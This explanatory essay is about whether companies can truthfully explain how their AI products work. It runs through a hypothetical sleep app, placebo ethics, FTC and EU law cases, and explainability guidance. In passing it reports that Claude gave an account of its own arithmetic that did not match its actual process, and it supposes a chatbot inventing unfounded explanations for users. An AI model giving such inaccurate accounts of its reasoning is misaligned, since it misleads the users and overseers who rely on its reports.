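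Jauhar and colleagues make a good case that serotonin is involved in depression in some people. But they conclude only that it plays a role in people who have depression or are vulnerable to it, and that brain scans suggest the serotonin system is disturbed. These findings fall far short of establishing a serotonin shortage that a pill corrects. On the scale used for the sleep app, their evidence would raise the claim that serotonin is involved from "conjecture" to "partly supported", but it would not change the grade of the claim that drugs correct an imbalance.

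### Whether the drugs work

None of this settles whether antidepressants work. Kendrick and Collinson, in *Antidepressants and the serotonin hypothesis of depression*, report that about 25% of people taking antidepressants in trials experience a substantial effect, compared with about 10% of those taking placebos. So for every 100 people treated, about 15 get a substantial benefit that a placebo wouldn't have given them. This benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on any theory about serotonin.

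Newspapers nevertheless reported the umbrella review as casting doubt on drugs that millions of people take. Kendrick and Collinson describe patients reacting on social media with fear, guilt and anger. They worry that some would stop their tablets suddenly, which can cause withdrawal symptoms and risk a relapse. Patients who had accepted the drugs because of the story had reason to doubt them when the story failed. The sleep company faces the same risk if somebody disproves its body-clock explanation.

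Moncrieff thinks the mechanism matters for another reason. She raises the possibility that antidepressants blunt emotions in general, leaving people with fewer highs as well as fewer lows. Kendrick and Collinson say the evidence does not support this. But if it were true, it would clearly matter to consent, because someone might accept a drug that relieves depression and refuse one that dulls every feeling, even if both improved the same questionnaire score.

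Researchers could test for blunting without knowing how the drugs work, by asking patients about their good moods as well as their bad ones. So the mechanism matters here mainly as a clue to effects that a trial didn't measure. The sleep company's trial measured sleep, but the app might work by making people anxious about using their phones late at night. If so, some of them might prefer to give up the extra 22 minutes of sleep.

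### What doctors said and what patients did

Blease argued in 2014 that explaining depression wholly as a chemical imbalance is such a crude oversimplification that it amounts to deception. On this view, patients can't give informed consent unless they know that scientists don't fully understand the causes of depression, that social and psychological causes are probably important, and that experts disagree about how antidepressants work and how well.

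Blease's standard is strict. When Blease was writing, Britain's National Health Service website said that antidepressants are *thought* to work by changing the levels of certain chemicals in the brain. Blease objected even to this because it did not represent the state of the research. That seems a little harsh, since the wording presents the claim as a hypothesis. But "are thought to" does suggest that experts broadly agree, and a reader would not learn that they were still arguing.

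Psychiatrists have replied that few of them ever told patients anything so simple. In Psychiatric Times' *What We Tell Patients about Depression* (2021), Ronald Pies points out that patients may have misremembered what their psychiatrist said, and he knows of no study that checked. A psychiatrist who said that brain chemistry *may play some role* alongside other causes would have said nothing misleading. Pies accepts that psychiatrists' memories and notes can be wrong too. A small survey of British general practitioners, cited by Kendrick and Collinson, gives his view some support. Most of the doctors accepted chemical imbalance as one possible cause of depression, but they ranked it last of 13.

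This is a fair reply to the accusation that psychiatrists lied, but it does less to show that patients' consent was informed, because a patient who got the idea from an advertisement was just as mistaken as one who got it from a doctor. Blease thinks doctors have a duty to know about common misunderstandings and correct them. The American Psychiatric Association also used the phrase "imbalances in brain chemistry" on its public website. After Pies raised the matter, the association replaced the phrase with a statement that "the precise mechanism of action of psychiatric medications is not fully understood".

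The belief seems to be connected with how long people take the drugs. A shortage sounds like something that needs topping up for life, and Kendrick and Collinson cite ten interview-based studies in which this belief made it harder for people to stop. Patients in another 19 interviews, summarised in *Supporting antidepressant discontinuation*, often said they needed medication because of a chemical imbalance, and those who believed this were less likely to consider coming off the drugs. *Predicting intentions towards long-term antidepressant use* analysed questionnaires from 173 patients. Those who thought depression had a physical cause had more negative attitudes to stopping, although the belief that the drugs were necessary had the strongest association.

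These studies can't establish that the story kept people on the drugs. Pies mentions that the failure of talking therapy may lead patients to conclude that their depression is biological, and such patients might have good reason to continue. Staying on the drugs is also sometimes the right choice. About half of people treated for nine months or more may be able to come off them gradually without relapsing, which means many others can't. But long-term use may make stopping harder, and in older adults it is associated with a higher risk of serious harm. Patients need accurate information to decide whether to stop, and telling them they are short of serotonin encourages all of them to stay on the drugs.

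Studies cited by Blease found that patients who believed the story blamed themselves less, as its defenders would hope, but also expected to do worse and were less likely to change habits that might have contributed to their depression. The story also seemed to increase stigma among people without depression. Doctors who told it to encourage a reluctant patient to start treatment were thinking about that decision, but the patient still believed it when making later ones. Similarly, a user who thinks the sleep app tracks something they can't feel may keep paying for it for years, when going to bed at the same time every night might work as well.

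### The rule on placebos

The American Medical Association, or AMA, has a rule for treatments that depend on what the patient believes. Opinion 2.1.4 of its ethics code defines a placebo as a substance that the physician believes has no specific pharmacological effect on the condition. Physicians may use one only if they meet three conditions:

- They enlist the patient's cooperation, explaining that comparing different medications, including a placebo, can help them understand the condition.
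- They get the patient's general consent to receive a placebo, though they don't have to say when.
- They don't give a placebo merely to placate a difficult patient.

The second condition is much like authorized deception in research, because the patient knows that one of the pills may be inert but not which one.

Doctors don't always behave this way. In an American survey cited by Glackin, 62% of the specialists who replied thought it permissible to prescribe placebo treatments. Of the few who did so regularly, only 5% explicitly called them placebos. In a British survey, 66% of general practitioners considered it ethical to use inert placebos, yet 82% said placebos were unacceptable when they involved deception. Many doctors evidently don't consider a vague description deceptive.

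In *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012), the philosopher Anne Barnhill criticises the AMA's rule for making disclosure depend on what the individual physician believes. A doctor who privately doubts an accepted treatment has to call it a placebo. She suggests that doctors could instead defer to the medical community's consensus about what works. She also points out that if an undisclosed placebo is sometimes the best treatment available, the rule denies it to patients. She adds that there is little evidence about whether patients want to know.

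The Hastings Center's *When is it Ethical to Prescribe Placebos?* (2012) reports that two of the AMA's ethicists replied that doctors often have no consensus to defer to. They wrote that patients deserve to know if experts disagree about how or whether a drug works, and if their own doctor holds an unusual view. Their answer is the better one for anyone describing an AI system. Hardly anyone outside the company has heard of the sleep app's network, so there is no consensus about it to report.

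Some philosophers would allow more. Pugh (2014), in *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, argues that deceptive placebo use can be permissible because it can differ in kind from deception that undermines a person's autonomy. Glackin's defence rests partly on the doctor and patient both wanting the patient to get better. The sleep company's goals only partly match its users' goals, because the company also wants to sell subscriptions.

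### Placebos without deception

Barnhill's point about the best available treatment assumes that a placebo works better when patients don't know what it is. Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, tested whether it can work when they do. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain. Over three weeks, 37 took an *open-label placebo*, a placebo given to patients who are told that it is one, and 43 got no treatment but spent a similar amount of time with the same staff. The bottle said "placebo pills". These were the results at the end:

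| | Open-label placebo | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Had adequate relief in the past week | 59% | 35% |
| Fall in symptom severity (on a 500-point scale) | 92 points | 46 points |

Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who said what they thought was in the pills, 22 wrote "nothing" or named something like sugar or flour, and only one suspected a real drug.

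The trial was small and short, and it relied on what patients reported. People who had answered an advertisement for a "mind-body" study may have been unusually receptive. No group took placebos disguised as medicine, so the trial can't show whether honestly labeled placebos work as well as disguised ones.

Larger reviews have since found smaller effects. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants. On average, open-label placebos improved outcomes by 0.35 standard deviations, and by 0.47 in people with a diagnosed condition. Self-reported outcomes improved by 0.39, but objective measurements improved by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The pattern was similar in a later trial, *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and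 colleagues, 2025), where three months of open-label placebos did not reduce the number of headache days, though patients reported less disability and a better quality of life.

Deceptive placebos may not do much better. Fendel and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which deceptive placebos improved patients' own reports by 0.26 standard deviations and observers' ratings by 0.13. The trials differed too much for a direct comparison, but nothing here suggests that patients lose a large benefit when doctors are honest.

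The colleague could find some support in what Kaptchuk and colleagues told their patients. Before the trial, staff spent about 15 minutes explaining that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell. The pills were honestly labelled, but they came with a persuasive story about a mechanism. Fendel and colleagues found a benefit of 0.38 in trials that used this kind of explanation and 0.11 in trials without one. The difference was not statistically significant, and only eight comparisons had no such explanation, so the story may or may not have caused the larger benefit.

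If it is, the company has more reason to look for an encouraging explanation that is also true. Kaptchuk and colleagues could point to earlier research on placebos and conditioning, although they hadn't shown that conditioning was what helped these patients. The company has no comparable evidence about its network and body clocks. But it does have a trial showing that its product helps, which the makers of a sugar pill lack.

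### Labels and medical AI

Under section 201.57 of the US federal drug regulations, a prescription drug's label must summarise what is known about how the drug works in humans, and must say so if the mechanism is unknown. Prozac's label states that its exact mechanism is unknown and that the effect is presumed to be linked to the drug's blocking of serotonin reuptake. A doctor reading this can tell what has been observed from what is presumed. But the label does little for patients who read only the advertising. Prozac's website, for example, had a page called "How it works", which Moncrieff and colleagues cite among the places that publicised the link between serotonin and depression.

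Rules about medical AI have so far focused on whether patients know their doctor is using it. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen asks whether a surgeon who recommends removing a patient's prostate on the advice of an AI system has to mention the system. As he reads American law, doctors will generally not be liable for keeping quiet about it. He thinks the case for disclosure is stronger if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an outsized part in the decision, or if the hospital is using it to save money.

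Some states have since gone further. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label messages about a patient's care if generative AI wrote them and no licensed professional has reviewed them. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Neither law requires anyone to explain how the AI reaches its results.

The sleep app's users already know that it uses AI, because the company advertises this. But two of Cohen's conditions apply to the app, since nobody can say how the network chooses a bedtime and no doctor reviews the choice. A user who asks how the app works has shown that the answer matters to them. A law that allows a doctor to stay silent about the mechanism does not therefore allow a company to answer that user with a guess.

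Consent matters most on the screen where the app asks to record what people type. Swapping the typing data left the suggested bedtime unchanged on 160 of 200 evenings, but a user who reads the body-clock line above the button may well think the app can't work without that data. The company could include this screen in its trial, showing half the volunteers the line and the other half the result of the swaps. If 80% of the first group gave permission and only 50% of the second, about 30 users in every 100 would be sharing their typing because they didn't know that result. The company should tell those users the result and ask them again.

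## Checking the law on claims about how an AI system works

If nobody knows how a prescription drug works, its label must say so. No such rule applies to a sleep app, so the company could legally say nothing about how the app works. But if it publishes the body-clock line, it has to follow the general rules on advertising, which in the United States require claims to be backed by evidence as well as true.

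### Evidence before publication

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency and enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets out a three-part test: a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people, those people must be acting reasonably, and it must be *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The test does not include intent, so the colleague's sincere belief in the line is no defence.

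In a second statement, the FTC (1984) said that advertisers need a *reasonable basis* for any objective claim about a product before they publish it. It reasoned that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. This is close to the earlier argument that a flat statement about typing misrepresents the company's evidence.

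Under this rule, the FTC doesn't need to find out what the network does. If the company publishes the line without a reasonable basis, it breaks the law even if somebody later proves the line true. With such proof, the company might still avoid a lawsuit, because the FTC says it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that has turned out to be true.

The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts would consider reasonable. Swapping typing records took an afternoon, so the company can't say it was too expensive. Comparing users' typing with a laboratory measure of their body clocks would cost much more, and the company might argue that this is too much to ask for one sentence, but it could remove the mention of the body clock at no cost.

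The colleague's best precedent is *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc*, a 2008 appeal decision available on FindLaw. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a plausible statement that has not been tested in the most reliable way "cannot be condemned out of hand". In his example, the seller of a bandage treated with iodine can say, without running a trial, that it reduces the risk of infection, because it keeps dirt out of the cut and kills some bacteria. He also wrote that the FTC has to prove statements false, which is hard to reconcile with the 1984 policy.

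The example doesn't help the sleep company much, though, because the seller knows the bandage contains iodine, while nobody at the company knows whether the network uses the body clock.

### A working product with a false explanation

The company could also argue that the explanation hardly matters because the app works. A bolder version of this argument failed in the QT case, where the sellers of a pain-relief bracelet attributed its effect to "Q-Rays" and "bio-energy". In one study, active and inactive bracelets reduced patients' reported pain by the same modest amount, which suggests a placebo effect. The sellers said this justified their false claims, since a placebo works only if people are deceived. The court replied that the law has no exception for "beneficial deceit", and upheld an order requiring them to give up about $16 million in profits.

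This clearly rejects benevolent deception as a legal defence. But the sleep company has a better case on the facts than the bracelet's sellers, who knew their claims were false and whose product worked no better than a dummy.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co. et al* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a commercial can be deceptive even if the product works as claimed. Television commercials for a shaving cream appeared to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand, and real sandpaper of that type had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the cream could do what the commercials claimed and that the company had confirmed this in an experiment. It still found the commercials deceptive, because viewers wrongly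 believed that they were seeing the proof for themselves.

Two justices dissented on the plexiglass. They argued that if the cream really could shave sandpaper that quickly, viewers saw on screen just what they would have seen at home and had lost nothing.

The comparison with the commercials is imperfect because the body-clock line doesn't offer users a demonstration. Some earlier cases the majority relied on are closer. In those cases, sellers had lied about their line of business or hidden that their products were reprocessed, although the products were as good as customers expected. The Court quoted the principle that "the public is entitled to get what it chooses", even if it chooses out of ignorance. By the same reasoning, someone who picks a sleep app because it reads body clocks is entitled to one that does.

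### Workado's AI detector

The FTC has recently applied these rules to AI products. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. On its website, the company claimed that the tool was 98.3% accurate and that its training data included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. It also said the tool looked for patterns such as repetitive wording and a generic tone.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. Workado based its claim on the results for academic text, but most of its customers were checking marketing copy and other ordinary writing:

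| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workado's claim | 98.3% |
| The developers' best result on a mix of human and AI non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

The complaint describes the lowest figure, 53.2%, as barely better than a coin toss. This understates the model's performance a little, because a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If both of the lower figures come from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. But 53.2% was the relevant figure for a customer who wanted to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written advertisement.

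The FTC says the claim about training data, which described how the product came to work, was untrue. The claim also made the accuracy figure more convincing, since a customer with a blog would expect a detector trained on blogs to work on their posts. Yet the complaint's only charge concerns accuracy. The FTC quotes the explanation about repetitive wording, the part of the case most like the body-clock line, but does not examine whether it was true.

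Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it must email its subscribers about the settlement, have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how effective its detectors are, and keep any test results that cast doubt on its claims. If the sleep company were under a similar order, it would have to keep the results from the 160 evenings when swapping the typing changed nothing.

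The order doesn't require Workado to pay anything. An earlier version, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), would have required the company to publish its evidence online, but the final order doesn't. The FTC also turned down requests from two advocacy groups to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing.

### Evolv's scanners and Pieces' error rate

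Evolv's description of its technology was a bigger issue in the FTC's case against the company. Evolv makes scanners that use electromagnetic fields to look for weapons on people walking through, and it told customers that visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegations that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that the false alarm rate rose to as much as 50% at higher settings.

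The FTC also alleged that Evolv had advertised a report by a "fully independent third party" without revealing that Evolv itself had helped design the tests and remove negative findings. As in the shaving-cream case, customers got a false reason to believe a claim about performance.

These charges concern results and evidence, but the complaint also criticises how Evolv described its product. Evolv insisted that it sold a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

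Evolv settled in late 2024, again without admitting or denying the allegations. The agreed order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence for claims about weapons detection, false alarms, and any material aspect of a product's "nature, or central characteristics", including its use of AI. This last requirement has no equivalent in Workado's order, and it would probably cover a story like the body-clock line.

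Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it didn't have to refund what they had already paid. Ferguson explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using the provision behind this case to recover money for past violations. The FTC can still seek compensation for customers under a different provision, so a company today can't be sure whether it would face a bill like the bracelet sellers'.

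American states have their own consumer laws. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", its term for a type of serious error, of less than 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that advertising it may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

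If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than 1 in 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. This assumes that Pieces counted errors per summary, which a reader couldn't tell from the advertisement.

To address this problem, the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denies wrongdoing, that its figure was accurate and that the settlement focused solely on the error rate. The case therefore concerned only the system's results.

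In all three cases, the authorities mainly challenged claims about how well a product worked. This may be because such claims are easier to disprove, or because they do more obvious harm. None of the cases shows what would happen to a company if its AI product worked as advertised but its explanation of how the product worked was a guess.

### The procedure actually applied

European data protection law deals with explanations more directly. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this, and another court asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to do.

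In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22) that the credit firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. This wording in effect requires a faithful explanation, so a firm can't comply by giving a plausible account of how lenders generally assess people.

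The firm couldn't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula either, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. The Court suggested telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The sleep company's engineers ran the same test on typing, but here it would be applied to one person's case. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

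This right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused phone contract can count, but a suggested bedtime the user is free to ignore almost certainly doesn't.

### The AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to supply correct and clear instructions covering the system's capabilities and limitations. These instructions are for the organisations that use the system, such as employers and banks, not the people it assesses. Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

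The EU changed some of the dates in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5, deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13, instructions for use: stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
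| Article 13, instructions for use: AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but see below |

It is unclear how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not list the article among the postponed parts of the Act, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed.

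### The body-clock line under both systems

In the United States, the line is an objective claim, because the network either uses the body clock or doesn't. If the company's survey shows that most readers think scientists have confirmed the line, the company will have trouble arguing that this reading is unreasonable. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the company wants the line because it might change what people do. The company also needs a reasonable basis for the claim, which it probably lacks because the part about the body clock is still a conjecture.

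The company should check its claims about results in the same way. The trial tested the whole app, not the AI alone, so it supports "Our app's users slept 22 minutes longer on average than people given standard advice" but not "Our AI adds 22 minutes to your sleep."

The most relevant EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which isn't specifically about AI. It bans claims that mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts and regulators can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. An untested claim can therefore break the law in the EU for much the same reason as in the US.

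| Law | Likely result for the body-clock line |
|---|---|
| US reasonable-basis rule | Breaks it, because the company has too little evidence |
| EU rules on unfair commercial practices | Probably breaks them, if a regulator asks for evidence |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Does not apply, because users can ignore the suggested bedtime |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably does not apply, because the line is a company's description of its AI and not a technique that the AI uses |
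| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Do not apply, unless the app counts as high-risk |

The last row could change if the company sold the app as a treatment for insomnia, since the app might then be a medical device. The FTC might not act even on a likely breach, because it can pursue only a small share of misleading advertisements and an app that helps people sleep would not be an obvious priority.

### Vague praise and chatbots

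A company can try to avoid the reasonable-basis rule by making its claims vaguer. The FTC generally ignores *puffery*, exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The smartest way to fall asleep" would probably qualify. But the FTC also considers context. It refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement because, alongside other inflated claims, the phrase made the antenna seem better than its rivals.

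"Powered by advanced AI" is harder to classify. It is true of the sleep app and gives users almost no information, yet the students who heard that AI was controlling an ordinary mouse expected much more from it. The bracelet's sellers also became vaguer after the court banned most of their old claims, carrying on with testimonials and what Easterbrook called "vaporous statements".

The FTC generally doesn't object to an opinion if the company states it correctly and customers understand its source and limits. The version of the line labeled as an untested guess should therefore be acceptable, if the guess is sincere. But the label has to be as easy to see as the guess, because the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

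Explanations that a chatbot writes on the spot are a harder problem. Suppose the sleep app has a chat window and a user asks why it suggested 10:40. A language model answers, "Your typing shows that your body clock is running late." Nobody at the company wrote or approved this sentence, and the next user may get a different one. The 1984 policy requires companies to have evidence for the claims in an advertisement before publishing it, but this company can't gather evidence for each chatbot answer in advance.

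The lack of a human author probably won't protect the company, since the American test doesn't depend on intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information its website's chatbot had given a passenger. But an airline can check its chatbot's answers against its actual fares, while the sleep company has no correct answer to check against.

Lenders face the same difficulty under the GDPR. A bank could ask a language model to explain each refusal in friendly language that customers might find clear. But if the model behaved as Claude did when it described carrying the 1, its account would not match the procedure "actually applied". The bank would have to check each explanation against the system that made the decision, or tell customers only how the decision would change if their data were different.

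## Writing an explanation that admits what is not known

The sleep company still needs an explanation to put on the screen. Several organisations have published advice on explaining AI systems to users, but most of it assumes that the writer knows how the system works.

### What the published guidance asks for

Writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should meet four principles:

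- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

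The body-clock line meets the first two principles, neither of which requires an explanation to be true. The company can't show that the line meets the third, and its brevity is no excuse. Phillips and colleagues accept very simple explanations, such as a tornado warning that doesn't mention why forecasters issued it, but a simple explanation still has to be accurate.

They illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a photograph of an apple, it should reply that it can't find a bird, and if a photograph of a bird is too blurry, it should say so instead of guessing the species. This principle covers cases in which the system's answer is unreliable, but not the sleep company's other difficulty, that nobody knows how the network arrives at its good answers.

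Google is more open about that difficulty. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the research team's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, updated 2021), acknowledges that even developers may not know precisely how their AI works. It recommends partial explanations, which leave out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful. The sleep company could follow this advice by naming only the app's three inputs. That would suit someone who only wants a bedtime, but a user who asks how the app works may assume that the company knows the rest.

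The chapter also suggests that designers might hide the system's confidence in an answer if showing it "could create mistrust". Its example is a misleadingly high score, which designers have good reason to hide, but a marketing team could take the phrase as permission to hide a low score. Google has since revised the guidebook for generative AI. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five newer principles, covering topics such as users' autonomy and feedback, but none addresses whether an explanation is true.

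British guidance comes closest to requiring an admission. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. In a checklist in *Task 3*, a part for technical teams, they ask organisations that use explanation tools on a black box to tell people that the tools don't give a full picture. They also ask for "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable" accounts. A later passage leaves out "accurate", and the body-clock line would meet that weaker standard.

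The ICO also advises organisations to choose interpretable models over black boxes when they use phone sensor data to support decisions about individuals. On that advice, the sleep company should first check whether a simple rule does nearly as well as its network. If so, it could use and publish the rule. The guidance is good practice, not a statutory code, and has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. The ICO (2026) has consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions.

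The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, is more permissive than NIST, whose accuracy principle has no exception for beneficial deception. The IEEE's recommendations on affective systems, which recognise or imitate emotions, allow deception that benefits the person deceived and not the system itself, for example in caring for older people. The designer has to justify the deception, and an outside authority such as a regulator should certify the justification. The IEEE's wording does not mention the company that sells the system, which is much more likely than the system to benefit from a deception.

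None of these four sets of advice deals directly with the colleague's problem, a guess that experts find plausible and nobody has tested.

### Accurate words in a manipulative design

Even an accurate text can fail if designers hide it or use it for something else. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, took five kinds of manipulative interface design and worked out how companies could apply them to explanations. In the sleep app, they might look like this:

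| Pattern | How it works | Example in the sleep app |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people who want an explanation or control | A request for typing data with buttons for "OK" and "Not now" but none for "No" |
| Obstruction | Makes the explanation hard to find or understand | A warning for night-shift workers three menus down |
| Sneaking | Uses the explanation for a hidden purpose | A "Why this bedtime?" page that advertises mattresses |
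| Interface interference | Steers people towards the settings the company prefers | "Hide explanations" switched on from the start |
| Forced action | Demands something before explaining | "Turn on typing access to see why we suggested 10:40" |

Chromik and colleagues also describe a dilemma for honest designers. If a system has hundreds of inputs, listing them all would overwhelm users, but listing only some may mislead them, especially if the company picks the ones that sound most respectable. The sleep app has only three inputs, so the company has no excuse for mentioning only typing.

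### Rewriting the sentence

The writer can replace the original sentence, "Our AI reads your body clock from the way you type," in five steps, using the grades the engineers gave each claim.

The first step is to lead with the outcome evidence, because it is the best-supported thing the company can tell people and the most useful to someone deciding whether to try the app:

> In a trial of 400 people, those who used this app slept 22 minutes longer on average than those who got standard sleep advice.

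The sentence credits the app, not the AI, and names the comparison, which "clinically tested" would not. This matters because citations can raise people's trust even when they only weakly support a claim, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in summarising earlier experiments.

Next, the writer states the tested mechanism claims plainly. So far the engineers have swapped only the typing records. Suppose they now do the same for the other inputs, and the suggested bedtime changes on 130 of 200 evenings for movement and 70 for phone use. The writer can add:

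> The app suggests a bedtime based on your movement, phone use and typing. In our tests, changing the movement data altered the suggestion on about two evenings in three, and changing the typing data altered it on one in five.

Sentences that state tested claims need no "may" or "we believe". If a writer hedges them as well as the guesses, readers can't tell which is which.

The third step is to mark the conjecture as a conjecture:

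> We think the AI may be picking up your body clock, but we have not tested this.

The writer should label a guess about how the app works as a guess in the same sentence, so that nobody can quote the guess alone in an advertisement without cutting the sentence. The writer should also consider leaving the guess out, because it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the app.

The fourth step is to say what is unknown:

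> We do not know which patterns in your data the AI responds to, or how much of the benefit comes from the AI and how much from the evening reminder.

"AI is complex" would not do here, because it suggests that somebody understands the system but finds it hard to explain.

Finally, the text should tell people when not to rely on the app:

> We have not tested the app on people who work nights, so don't rely on it if you do. If you snore heavily or still feel tired after a full night's sleep, see a doctor, even if the app seems to help.

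Warnings about some limits are more useful when the limits apply. Google PAIR gives the example of a running app that warns, after six in the evening, that its routes don't take street lighting into account. It prefers this to "Be careful on your evening run", which gives the runner nothing to act on. The sleep app could tell a user, "Your phone has hardly moved since 6 pm, so tonight's suggestion may be wrong." It could also withhold its suggestion that evening, as the bird program does with the blurry photograph.

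All five steps together produce too much text for a phone's welcome screen. The final version might be:

> In our trial, people who used this app slept 22 minutes longer on average than people who got standard advice. The app suggests a bedtime based on your movement, phone use and typing, but we don't know exactly how its AI turns that data into a bedtime. We haven't tested the app on people who work nights, so we don't recommend relying on it if you do.

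The test results, the advice about seeing a doctor and the guess about the body clock (if it is kept) can go on a page one tap away. If the company's records show that few people open that page, the company should move the advice about doctors to the welcome screen, but it can leave the guess where it is.

### What admitting uncertainty does to users

The colleague will probably object that this version puts people off, and some evidence supports this. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see a standard one-line disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further.

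Lower trust can be an improvement. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. The cards shifted people's preferences between language models and ordinary search for medical questions, but people still preferred a language model for emotional companionship. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, not how often people followed good or bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust was better placed.

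A general warning can also make people use a helpful system less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made users less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, without making them more accurate. Suppose the sleep app gives good advice on 80 evenings out of 100, and the warning "our AI can make mistakes" lowers the share of suggestions a user follows from 60% to 50%, for good and bad suggestions alike. Over those 100 evenings, the user follows eight fewer good suggestions and two fewer bad ones. The warning does more harm than good unless following a bad suggestion harms the user more than four times as much as following a good one helps.

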